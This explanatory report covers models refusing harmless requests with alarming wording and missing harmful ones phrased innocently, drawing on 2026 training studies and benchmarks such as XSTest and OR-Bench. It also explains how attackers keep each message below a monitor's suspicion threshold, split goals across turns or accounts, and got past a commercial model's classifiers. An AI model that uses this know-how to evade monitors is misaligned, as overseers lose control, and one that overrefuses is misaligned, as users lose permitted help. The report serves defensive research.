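# Refusal-trigger minimisation: harmful requests that do not look harmful, and how they are detected

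## What does it mean to avoid a model's refusal triggers?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Developers turn one into a chat assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, by training it further on examples of the answers they want. Some examples teach it to refuse requests for help with, for instance, fraud or a weapon. But models learn to refuse requests because of alarming wording as well as actual harm, so they refuse some harmless requests that sound bad (researchers call this overrefusal) and answer some harmful ones that sound innocent.

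A refusal trigger is any feature of a request that makes a model more likely to refuse, whether or not that feature has anything to do with harm. In refusal-trigger minimisation, an attacker pursues a prohibited result through messages with as few of these features as possible. The refusal mechanism stays intact but is less likely to activate. This is a problem for defenders because many safeguards judge messages one at a time, and there may be no single message that is harmful on its own.

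### How developers train a model to refuse

The usual recipe is short. As Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, set it out, a developer collects harmful requests and pairs each with a refusal, then collects harmless requests and pairs each with a helpful answer. Training adjusts the model's internal parameters to make this sum small:

L = α × (loss on harmful requests paired with refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on harmless requests paired with answers)

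The loss on a pair is high when the model gives the desired response a low probability. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. A high α makes the model better at resisting attacks but less reliable at helping ordinary users.

Xue and colleagues compare three ways to fill in the recipe. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates written refusals. The second method is a variant that puts a few compliant words before each refusal, so that the model learns to refuse even after it has started to comply. The reason for this variant is evidence that safety training acts mostly on the first words of an answer. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), a study of how single words affect refusal, credits that finding to earlier work by Qi and colleagues. In the third method, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses and a rule-based check rewards the safe ones.

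The training objective rewards refusals after some texts and answers after others, without defining harm. The model can therefore learn to refuse based on any feature that distinguishes the two groups.

Researchers call such features triggers, but they use the word differently. In their abstract, Xue and colleagues use it for every cue in the training data that elicits a refusal. In the body of the paper, they narrow it to the harmless cues, meaning what remains of a harmful request once the harmful part is removed. In a request for help with a fake testimonial video, "create a video" and "Can you help me" are triggers in this narrow sense. *Intent Laundering* (2026), a study of datasets used to test safety, uses "triggering cues" for words and phrases with openly negative or sensitive connotations, which is close to the opposite meaning. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle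 images as well as text, an "unsafe trigger" is the smallest unit of content that violates a policy, so the trigger is the harm itself. *Which Words a Model Fears* mentions older work on "universal triggers", which are strings that an attacker adds to change a model's output. The rest of this report uses three terms with fixed meanings.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | Any feature of a request that raises the chance of refusal, whether or not it bears on harm | Both examples below |
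| Alarm word | A refusal trigger that is an overtly negative or sensitive word or phrase | "Kill", in a question about stopping a computer program |
| Incidental trigger | A harmless feature of harmful training examples that the model has come to link with refusal | "Can you help me" |

### The safeguards around the model

Trained refusal is rarely a model's only defence. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) describe two typical layers. The first is the model's own safety training, which they call brittle. The second is a monitor, a separate system that reads the interaction and can flag or block it. The simplest monitors are filters. An input classifier checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks what the model writes.

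Monitors also differ in memory. A stateless monitor judges each message alone, while a stateful one carries information forward from earlier messages.

Commercial systems use more than two layers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released in September 2026, describes a monitor with two tiers. A fast classifier scans every conversation for content about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and sends what it finds to a slower model, the "safety reasoner", which decides where a response falls in a list of threats and blocks the high-risk ones. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI also checks the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. A small classifier that reads activations is called a probe. When the activation patterns suggest that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen and runs a separate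 check, then either blocks the answer or lets it resume.

Other layers concern the user more than the text. Accounts that cross a risk threshold go to deeper automated review and in some cases to a human reviewer. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, or ban it. OpenAI also looks for patterns such as repeated attempts that escalate towards a harmful outcome. For accounts it rates as higher risk, the company also makes the model refuse a broader range of requests and gives its monitors more context, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). "Trusted access" programmes give vetted researchers and security professionals help that the general public cannot get, though OpenAI still monitors them.

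Anthropic uses a similar stack and calls it "defence in depth", since no layer is perfect and the combination is harder to beat. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block a band of requests it knows are probably harmless, called the safety margin, so that a request must look very clearly safe to pass. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on the model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic can reduce such errors by rewriting the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate blocked from allowed content. It did this for biology, where it had launched Fable 5 with a very broad classifier and refined it afterwards.

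### Wording, purpose and effect

Each of these layers has to evaluate the wording of a request, the purpose behind it, or what the answer would enable someone to do.

Wording is the easiest refusal trigger to read and the least reliable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing overrefusal, gives the example "How to kill a python process". The word "kill" is alarming, and the opening can look like a question about killing a snake, but a programmer who types this wants to stop a program written in Python.

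Purpose matters more, but it is often unclear from the text of a request. Anthropic's July 2026 account of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards gives the example of professional security testers, who break into systems at the owner's request. They do much of what a criminal intruder does, because their job is to imitate one. The two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a user can lie about both. Anthropic therefore expects to block this class of request for Fable 5 until it has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate. It would then be judging purpose mainly by checking users' identities, rather than by the wording of their requests.

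The effect depends on the answer as well as the request. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same series of questions may stay safe if the model gives only general guidance and become harmful if it supplies actionable details. A monitor that reads only the questions cannot tell these cases apart. The effect also depends on what the user could get elsewhere. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real software flaw. If an attacker had tricked a model into finding it in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal. The same behaviour from the model today would give the attacker nothing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

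A request's wording, its purpose and the effect of the answer can vary independently. Alarming wording with a harmless purpose leads to overrefusal. A request with a harmful purpose does no damage if the answer is useless, whether or not a safeguard detects it. An attacker who minimises refusal triggers keeps the harmful purpose and effect, and changes only the signs of them that the safeguard can detect.

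### The attack as a constrained problem

This can be put as a problem in optimisation. Let h be a prohibited goal and m₁, …, mₖ the attacker's messages. Suppose that a safeguard gives each message a suspicion score σ and refuses or flags it when the score reaches a threshold θ. The attacker's problem is then:

maximise the probability of achieving h with the answers to m₁, …, mₖ

subject to σ(mₜ) < θ for every message mₜ

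The score and threshold follow Pramod and colleagues, whose monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10. Trained refusal fits the same scheme if σ stands for the model's own tendency to refuse. An output classifier adds a second constraint, which applies to the model's answers. A stateful monitor replaces σ(mₜ) with a score for the whole history up to mₜ, so a sequence may break the constraint even if each message passes alone. The defender chooses the threshold θ, and lowering it restricts the attacker more but also catches more harmless users.

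An attacker might satisfy the constraint with a single message that keeps its purpose and loses its alarm words. The other route is decomposition, which means splitting a prohibited goal into parts that each look acceptable alone. Pramod and colleagues define it formally. The attacker turns h into a sequence of requests q₁, …, qₖ such that

q₁ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, and qᵢ ⊭ h for every i.

The symbol ⊨ means "suffices to accomplish". The requests together accomplish the goal, but none does so alone. In direct harm, by contrast, at least one message accomplishes a harmful goal by itself, and a monitor needs no context to catch it. The harmful examples that Pramod and colleagues took from an earlier dataset contain three to thirteen requests each, with a median of seven. The definition still holds if an attacker mixes in unrelated harmless requests.

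A second formula describes the same attack from the monitor's side. Write τₜ₋₁ for the history before message mₜ. The attacker aims for messages with

P(h | mₜ) ≈ 0 but P(h | τₜ₋₁, mₜ) → 1.

The message gives almost no reason to suspect h when read alone, but makes h nearly certain when read after the earlier messages. The two formulas are not equivalent. The one with ⊨ concerns effect, and a request can fail to accomplish a goal by itself but still reveal it. For example, asking how to disable a particular shop's alarm does not accomplish a robbery, but it suggests that one is planned. Decomposition in the ⊨ sense therefore does not guarantee that an attack will escape notice, and how closely real attacks approach the other sense has to be measured.

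According to *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026), a safeguard that looks only at the current request is enough in principle when an attacker asks for a harmful capability directly, but a request that serves harmless and harmful users equally well stays ambiguous however good the classifier is. Defending against such requests requires memory of earlier ones. OpenAI's threat model for cybersecurity includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful whole. Its tests on self-harm and violence include conversations in which typically no single message reveals the intent.

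Avoiding refusal triggers differs from the more familiar kind of jailbreak, a jailbreak being any prompt that gets a model past its safeguards. Much early work on jailbreaks put the whole goal into one prompt and tried to override the refusal, either by refining the prompt over many trials or by adding a string of characters optimised by an algorithm. Shen and colleagues argue that even when such a prompt is disguised, it exposes the harmful goal within one turn, where modern safeguards are likely to detect it.

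Recent results fit that argument. OpenAI assembled a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had generated to break earlier GPT models, and ran them without the surrounding safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the cybersecurity prompts, against 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On high-risk biology prompts, the figures were 97.3 and 5.8 per cent. The comparison favours the newer model because the prompts were designed to break older ones. Still, half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so familiarity with known tricks doesn't fully explain the gain. As open attempts to overcome refusals get harder, disguising harmful requests becomes relatively more attractive to attackers.

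### A harmless example: the secret number

Suppose a model is given a secret whole number between 1 and 1,000,000 and must not reveal it, but may answer other questions, including yes-or-no questions about the number. A player could try to override the rule by demanding the number and arguing, tricking or pressuring the model into giving it, whereas a player who minimises triggers never asks for the number itself.

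That player asks whether the number is greater than 500,000, then keeps halving the remaining range. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so k answers can distinguish at most 2ᵏ possibilities. Guaranteeing success with a million numbers therefore takes twenty answers, because 2¹⁹ is only 524,288 and 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. After the first answer 500,000 candidates remain, after the tenth fewer than a thousand, and after the twentieth only one.

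The last of the twenty questions might be whether the secret number is greater than 614,207. To a stateless monitor, this question looks just like the first, because its answer alone leaves hundreds of thousands of candidates. But combined with the previous nineteen answers, it identifies the number, and a monitor that stores those answers can detect this. The twentieth turn is the closure turn, the first at which the answers given so far are together enough to achieve the prohibited goal.

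However, remembering earlier answers does not determine when to stop answering. A limit of ten answers protects the number quite well but also spoils the game for anyone who is just playing. Two accounts can get around the limit by each asking about ten different binary digits of the number and pooling the answers.

In several respects, the analogy makes the attacker's task look too easy. A player in the game needs only information, but most serious harm also takes skill, materials and correct assembly, and a person who has every relevant fact may still fail in the lab. OpenAI bases its biological safeguards on this difference. It expects that someone pursuing a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps, so it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer and relies on refusals, blocks and bans to obstruct the person repeatedly.

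The game's answers are also always true, whereas a real model makes mistakes. An attacker who cannot tell good output from bad gains less, and Anthropic lowers its severity rating for a jailbreak when the user needs expert judgement to sort the results. Real steps, unlike bits, do not contribute equally. One difficult step may matter more than all the others together, so a defender can concentrate on it.

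In another respect, the game makes the defender's task too easy, because anyone can compute that the twentieth answer completes the set. For a real goal, Shen and colleagues have to define completion as the point where the information is "sufficient for a capable actor", and people can disagree about how capable that actor is.

### The basic measures

A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. The false-positive rate matters so much because misuse is rare. If 100 out of a million conversations are harmful, a monitor that catches all 100 with a false-positive rate of 10 per cent also flags about 100,000 harmless conversations, a thousand for every harmful one. Pramod and colleagues therefore measure recall while keeping the false-positive rate within a fixed limit. They set the limit at 10 per cent and note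 that earlier work on controlling AI agents set it at 2 per cent.

AUROC, or AUC for short, is the chance that a detector scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on how the detector ranks cases, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold, and a good value does not guarantee that a usable threshold exists.

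The benchmark of Pramod and colleagues applies both measures to decomposition attacks against AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as email and web search. A monitor that read the full conversation reached an AUC of 0.96 and caught 96 per cent of harmful cases within the budget. A stateless monitor that saw only the agent's current message reached 0.90 and caught 78 per cent. It should have done little better than guessing if every step had been as innocent as the ideal attack requires, which suggests that many single steps in these conversations contained signs of harm. This may be partly because the monitor judged the agent's actions rather than the user's requests. It may also matter that one model wrote all the agents' messages, since real agents may announce their actions less plainly. Neither measure records when a monitor flags an attack, so Pramod and colleagues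 also test whether the flag falls inside the harm window, the span from an agent's first harmful commitment to the execution of the harmful goal.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that a study counts as having obtained the prohibited result, so it depends on how the study defines success. Xue and colleagues search each response for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" and count an attack as successful when they find none. Under that rule, even a vague or wrong answer counts as a success. In its tests against attackers who adapt over several turns, OpenAI instead checks whether a response could meaningfully help with the harmful request. This standard is stricter and requires a judge to assess the responses.

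The number of attempts also matters. OpenAI counts a defence against n attempts as successful only if the model withstands all n. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of success, an attacker with 50 attempts would have about a 64 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker learns from each failure.

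## Why do models learn to refuse harmless wording?

The requests a model learns to refuse differ from those it learns to answer in harm, but they can also differ in alarm words, the ordinary phrases around those words and the layout of the prompt. Several studies from 2026 trained models on known examples and then measured which harmless requests they refused. Fewer studies tested whether relying on wording also lets harmful requests through.

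### How a harmless phrase comes to predict refusal

In the loss that Xue and colleagues minimise, harmful requests paired with refusals have the weight α, and harmless requests paired with answers have the weight 1 − α. The loss on a single request x with desired response y is

ℓ(x, y) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Each yₜ is a token of the response, which is a word or part of a word. Training lowers ℓ by making each token more probable given everything before it, including the whole request. In the fake testimonial video example, training therefore makes a refusal more probable not only after "fake" but also after "create a video" and "Can you help me", so such phrases can become incidental triggers.

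The harmless examples could correct this if they included many requests to create videos, each with a helpful answer, because "create a video" would then stop predicting refusal. But developers often use general-purpose material such as Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and answers. This material differs from the harmful examples in topic and style as well as in harm, so a model can tell the two groups apart without learning what harm is. At α = 1 the harmless examples drop out of the loss, and a model can achieve a low loss by refusing everything.

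*Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes the same spread of refusals from another angle. After a training step on a harmful request x, the probability of refusing some other request x′ changes roughly in proportion to a similarity K between them:

ΔP(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K compares the gradients of two requests, x and x′, which describe how the model's output would shift if each parameter changed slightly. When the gradients are alike, a parameter change that makes the model refuse x also makes it refuse x′. The researchers computed K for small samples of harmful, alarming but harmless, and ordinary requests. The similarity between harmful requests and alarming but harmless ones was high throughout fine-tuning and barely changed, which suggests that it came from the model's earlier general training. As safety training went on, refusals of both kinds rose together. Even for a question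 about how hurricanes form, a small model's probability of refusing rose to about 10 per cent in the early and middle stages.

### Testing the harmless remainders

To test their account, Xue and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove the harmful content from each harmful training example and keep the rest, then checked that GPT-4o would answer what remained. One example, about stealing documents from an office, became a request about retrieving documents legally. GPT-4o then reworded each harmless request in three versions, ranging from close to loose. The closest kept every person, object and action, the middle one could drop one of these, and the loosest could drop any number of them. In the office example, the loosest version was "Discuss how to safely obtain documents from an office environment".

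The main test used an "uncensored" variant of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama-3, which answered most harmful requests before the experiment. The table shows the share of harmless requests it refused.

| Harmless request | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder of a harmful example | 3.6% | 71.4% | 100% |
| Reworded, same content | 3.2% | 70.6% | 100% |
| Up to one element dropped | 3.2% | 64.3% | 99.6% |
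| Any number of elements dropped | 2.0% | 45.4% | 96.4% |

The column for α = 1 has the most dramatic results but is the weakest evidence about triggers. The model refused almost everything, and the loss included no harmless examples to discourage that. The column for α = 0.2 is better evidence. That model also trained on helpful answers, weighted four times as heavily as the refusals, and still refused most of the remainders. Refusals fell as the rewordings became less similar to the training examples, as expected if the model had tied refusal to their content. Simple paraphrase made almost no difference, so the model had learned more than exact strings of words.

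In Llama-2, an older Meta model, refusal rates fell in a similar way as the wording grew more distant, after training with a few compliant words before each refusal. At α = 0.2 it refused 67 per cent of the remainders and 32 per cent of the most distant rewordings. It had already refused 22 per cent of the remainders before this training, and may have picked up similar triggers during Meta's earlier safety training.

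Xue and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned Llama-2's activations on everyday requests from the Koala dialogue collection with its activations on the extracted triggers. They measured cosine similarity, which is high when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and averaged it over the network's later layers. The requests that the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were to theirs, whether the comparison used the 5 nearest triggers or the 20 nearest. This extends the pattern to requests not derived from the training data. It remains a correlation, though, and it comes from a model trained at α = 1, where refusals were common everywhere.

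### Harmless data that match the triggers

If incidental triggers cause overrefusal, the natural remedy is to train the model to answer the same harmless content helpfully. Xue and colleagues replaced roughly 22,000 generic Alpaca examples with 248 harmless examples built from the triggers. The results for the Llama-3 model were as follows.

| Measure | Before training | Generic data | Matched data |
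|---|---|---|---|
| Refused: everyday requests (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Refused: school mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Refused: database queries (SQL-1K) | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| Refused: alarming but harmless requests (OR-Bench-Hard) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Attack success (SorryBench) | 86% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Attack success (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The matched data removed much of the overrefusal, but on every test the model still refused more harmless requests than it had before safety training. (The paper's text puts refusals below that baseline, but its figures contradict this.) The matched data also raised attack success on SorryBench, a set of unsafe requests, from 1.4 to 8.0 per cent. With reinforcement learning in place of imitation, attack success rose from 8 to 25 per cent, while refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell from 98 to 57 per cent.

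Xue and colleagues also varied how closely the harmless data matched the triggers. When they built the data from the middle rewordings instead of the triggers themselves, refusals on Koala rose from 21 to 55 per cent and attack success on SorryBench fell from 8.0 to 3.5 per cent. With the farthest rewordings, refusals reached 60 per cent, about the same as with the generic data. So the lower refusal rate came from the close match, not from the smaller number of examples.

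The comparison probably overstates the remedy's benefit, because the model trained with generic data did unusually badly, refusing 96 per cent of school mathematics problems. Xue and colleagues suggest that their method helped so much on technical tasks because words such as "drop" and "execute" sound risky but are routine in database work, but such words can't explain the refusals of mathematics problems. More likely, the model had come to refuse almost anything that did not resemble Alpaca. Generic data did much better in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, where a similar recipe of 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals left another version of Llama-3 refusing 41 per cent of the OR-Bench prompts, compared with 99.9 per cent here.

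That paper also tests whether any alarming but harmless examples would do. Adding 250 of them to the usual training data, without matching them to the harmful examples, cut refusals on OR-Bench from 66 to 47 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B but did not reduce them at all for Llama-3. Before safety training begins, the paper's own remedy trains the model to give harmful and merely alarming requests different activations in a middle layer, which lowers the similarity K. This cut Llama-3's refusals on OR-Bench from 41 to 15 per cent and reduced the share of safe responses to harmful prompts only from 93 to 91 per cent. The model also lost some general ability, with accuracy on one set of science questions dropping from 56 to 51 per cent.

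Xue and colleagues used only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial systems are likely to have. They also counted refusals by looking for stock phrases, which misses unhelpful responses worded differently. This makes overrefusal look less common, and attacks more successful, than they are.

### What the opening words of a refusal teach

Kim and Kim (2026) found in *Refuse without Refusal* that the way refusals are written in the training data also affects how widely a model learns to refuse. They divided refusals into a statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale, which explains what is wrong with the request. They fine-tuned four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general instructions, changing only the form of the refusals between versions.

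When trained on both the statement and the rationale, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 39 per cent of the XSTest requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. When trained on the rationale alone, it answered 71 per cent, rising to 80 per cent if the rationale also named the requested action and its particular risk. Compliance with harmful requests stayed between 2 and 6 per cent on two direct tests. On four further collections, which included disguised requests, the model trained on rationales alone complied 20 per cent of the time on average, compared with 21 per cent for the model trained on both parts.

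When asked how to blow up a balloon, the model trained on both parts refused because the activity might cause harm, while the model trained on rationales gave instructions. When asked about blowing up a house, the model trained on rationales explained that this is illegal and dangerous, without writing "I cannot". Counting stock refusal phrases would score that response as a successful attack, so Kim and Kim used another language model as the judge. Its verdicts on harmless requests closely matched those of human readers.

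The polite refusal statement matters so much partly because of its position. When Kim and Kim moved it to the end of the response, the model answered 60 per cent of the harmless requests instead of 39. Repetition also matters. When they put "Thank you for asking!" before every rationale, the share of harmless requests answered fell from 71 to 44 per cent, even though the phrase is not a refusal. When they used fifteen different refusal statements instead of a single standard one, the model answered 55 per cent of the harmless requests.

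These results suggest that when every safety response opens the same way, the model first has to decide whether a request gets that opening, and a crude cue such as an alarm word is often enough for that. A rationale that begins with the requested action opens differently for each request, so the model would have to use more of the request's content. To find the most influential words, Kim and Kim blanked out one word of a request at a time and measured how the model's uncertainty about its first output token changed. They judged that, for the model trained on rationales, the most influential words carried the request's meaning in 78 of 79 XSTest requests. For the model trained on both parts, they judged this true of only 7 requests, and in 48 the influential words were merely risky ones.

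Kim and Kim also tried to attach refusal to single words. They used the statement only in training examples that contained a chosen word, such as "shoot" or "money", and tested 50 harmless requests for each word. For "shoot", the share of requests answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent, while models trained with other target words stayed at 88 or 90. The result for "money" is less clear. The share fell from 60 to 36 per cent when "money" was the target, but it also fell to 42 per cent when the target was any other word, so some of the damage spread beyond the chosen word. With only 50 requests per word, the gap between 36 and 42 per cent is three answers.

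*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training acts mostly on the first words of a response. It also reported that one Llama-2 model began 96 per cent of its responses to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this concentration on the first words to a training signal that is strongest on early tokens and decays along the response, and *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a theorem to the same effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a partial remedy. Training on examples in a staged order suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total as standard preference training, and the effect reached well into the response.

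### Does missed harm have the same cause?

Overrefusal and missed harm look like opposite faults, but a model that relies on surface features can commit both. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, divide a request into its intent, C, and the surface features, S, that go with refusals in training but do not make a request harmful. A toy version of that division shows when the two faults occur together. Let C = 1 if the purpose is harmful and S = 1 if the wording contains a trigger, with both 0 otherwise. Suppose that the model refuses when

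aC + bS ≥ 1,

where a and b are weights that it learns. If every harmful training example contains a trigger and no harmless one does, any weights with a + b ≥ 1 fit the training data perfectly. The model overrefuses if b ≥ 1, because a trigger alone is then enough. It misses harm without triggers if a < 1, because a harmful purpose alone is then too little.

| Learned weights | Harmless request with a trigger | Harmful request without a trigger |
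|---|---|---|
| a = 0.3, b = 1.2 | Refuses | Answers |
| a = 1.5, b = 1.2 | Refuses | Refuses |
| a = 0.6, b = 0.6 | Answers | Answers |
| a = 1.5, b = 0.3 | Answers | Refuses |

All four models look identical on the training data. Overrefusing and missing harm can therefore share a cause, but a model with one fault doesn't necessarily have the other. The toy model also suggests that training on matched harmless data has a limit. This data pushes b below 1 but doesn't constrain a, so a model in the first row could end up in the third, where it no longer overrefuses but still misses harm. Pushing a above 1 requires harmful examples that lack the trigger.

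The experiments of Xue and colleagues and of Kim and Kim show overrefusal. Neither compared harmful requests with and without the triggers. Attacks succeeded more often under Xue and colleagues' remedy. Some refusals of harmful requests may have depended on incidental triggers, but the model could equally have become less likely to refuse in general.

Liu and colleagues measured both faults in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They studied alarm words and the chat template, the fixed markers that a chat program puts around a user's message. During the first 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model's defence depended increasingly on the template. Over the next 60 steps, that dependence shrank while refusals of harmless requests kept rising. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from the template to alarm words. After about 100 steps, the reward was close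 to its maximum, and little training signal remained to teach the model about intent.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained in this way blocked 99.9 per cent of harmful requests but refused 74 per cent of harmless ones, averaged over three tests. Without the template, its defence dropped by 6.5 points. Liu and colleagues then added to the training harmless requests that reused influential words from the harmful ones, and a consistency term that trained the model to give the same safe response when it could not read the template.

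| Training | Harmless requests refused | Loss of defence without the template |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 74% | 6.5 points |
| With contrasting harmless requests only | 29% | 12.9 points |
| With the consistency term only | 70% | 2.6 points |
| With both | 31% | 3.6 points |

Each addition fixed one fault but left the other unchanged or made it worse. Adding only the harmless requests made the model rely more on the template, so weakening one surface cue can strengthen another. Including contrasting examples mattered more than the exact choice of words. In a version with supervised fine-tuning, random selection lowered average refusals from 49 to 35 per cent and selection by measured influence lowered them to 28 per cent. Random selection also weakened the defence more.

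The template is a special case because people who use a commercial chat service normally can't remove it. *Which Words a Model Fears* provides the most direct evidence about wording itself. In eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, changing one alarm word while keeping the meaning of the request lowered refusals by 5 to 29 points on harmless prompts and by 8 to 23 points on harmful ones. The same sensitivity therefore contributes both to refusing harmless requests and to failing to refuse harmful ones. However, the harmfulness of the responses rose by at most 0.04, so most of the lost refusals did not turn into harmful help. The study did not compare models before and after safety training, so it cannot show that this training creates the sensitivity. Xue and colleagues did make that comparison, but only for harmless requests.

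Some models come closer to the second row of the toy table. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, refused every harmful request in the test, with or without alarm words. It refused 59 per cent of harmless requests with alarm words and 8 per cent of those without. Because it refused every harmful request, the test could not show whether alarm words had a weaker effect on those refusals. SmolLM2, which refuses less, refused 66 per cent of harmful requests with alarm words and 59 per cent of those without.

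An older idea, which Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) called mismatched generalisation in *Jailbroken*, explains missed harm without relying on alarm words. General training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can follow some kinds of request that it never learned to refuse. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates the point as overfitting to the patterns in limited safety data. In the toy model, this corresponds to a weight a that is high for familiar kinds of request and low for unfamiliar ones.

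All four training remedies involved a similar trade-off. The table compares each with ordinary safety training in the same study, for models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Remedy | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless data matched to triggers (Xue and colleagues) | 99.9% → 59% | 1.4% → 8.0% |
| Rationales without refusal statements (Kim and Kim) | 61% → 29% | 2% → 6% |
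| Separating similar requests first (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*) | 41% → 15% | 7% → 9% |
| Contrasting requests and a consistency term (Liu and colleagues) | 74% → 31% | 0.1% → 2.9% |

The table does not rank the remedies, because they were tested and scored in different ways. Three of them change only how the model treats harmless requests or how it words a refusal. The fourth, from Liu and colleagues, also trains the model to stay safe when a familiar cue is missing, but that cue is the template, not an alarm word. None of the four deliberately adds harmful requests without alarm words, which are what an attacker who minimises triggers would send.

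## How can researchers tell which cues a safeguard reacts to?

Researchers can rarely tell from a single refusal what caused it. If a model declines to explain "How to kill a Python process", the word "kill" seems the likely cause, but the how-to phrasing or a resemblance to questions about hacking could also have triggered the refusal. To find out, researchers change one feature of the request, keep the rest as constant as they can, and check whether the safeguard's decision changes. This method works for a model's trained refusals, separate monitors and probes.

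A safeguard can raise a false alarm, by refusing or flagging harmless text, or miss harmful text and let it through. Each test request can expose only one of these errors, depending on whether the request is harmless or harmful.

| Test | Applied to the Python question | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless request with an alarm word | Send the question as it stands | False alarms |
| Comparison with word counts | Give a simple classifier only the words "kill", "Python", "process" and so on | Neither directly, but it shows whether the words alone give the answer away |
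| Harmless substitution | Take a harmful "How to" request and replace its content with something harmless | False alarms |
| Pair with shared vocabulary | Compare the question with one about killing a person | False alarms, and misses of harm that sounds harmful |

### Harmless requests that sound harmful

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 harmless questions written by hand, 25 in each of ten types. The Python question uses a homonym, a word with both a safe and an unsafe meaning. Other types include figures of speech ("kill time"), harmless targets such as weeds, safe settings such as video games, definitions, historical events, and private details of fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful contrasts by changing the harmless questions as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Without these contrasts, a model that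 answered everything would get a perfect score.

In 2023, Meta's Llama-2 fully refused 38 per cent of the harmless questions and partly refused another 22 per cent. It fully refused 24 of the 25 questions with a safe setting, even though it mostly recognised the setting. A model from the French company Mistral fully or partly refused fewer than 2 per cent of the harmless questions, but it also fully answered 64 per cent of the harmful ones.

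Röttger and colleagues attributed the refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models had learned crude rules such as refusing whenever "killing" came up. But the effect of such words also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation. When the researchers removed it from Llama-2, full refusals on the same questions dropped from 38 to 14 per cent.

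XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between leading models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six commercial models in August 2026 and found that they refused between 0.4 and 2.8 per cent of XSTest's harmless questions. The same models refused between 15 and 45 per cent of the requests in FalseReject, another collection of harmless requests. These figures support Röttger and colleagues' earlier warning that XSTest can reveal a weakness but cannot demonstrate a general strength.

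*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) replaces handwritten questions with a much larger, automatically generated collection. One language model wrote harmful requests in ten categories and turned them into harmless ones that still sounded sensitive. Three other models then voted on whether each result was safe. The final collection has 80,000 harmless prompts, including a hard subset of roughly 1,300 that several of the largest or newest models had refused, and about 600 toxic prompts as a control.

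The voting models sometimes reacted to alarm words themselves. To correct for this, Cui and colleagues had an unmoderated model answer the prompts that the voters had flagged, and kept a prompt if the voters judged the answer safe. In a comparison with expert labels, the voters still passed 16 per cent of the toxic prompts as safe. If 10 per cent of the prompts are toxic before the vote, the toxic share afterwards is

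(100 × 0.16) / (900 × 0.96 + 100 × 0.16) ≈ 1.8 per cent.

That is a small share of the full collection, but 1.8 per cent of 80,000 prompts is about 1,440, more than the hard subset contains. Mislabelled prompts could be much more common in the hard subset, because the researchers chose it by looking for refusals and models refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. Some of the "false alarms" on the hard subset may therefore be correct refusals. The subset also can't be used to estimate how often models refuse ordinary users, because it includes only prompts that models had refused.

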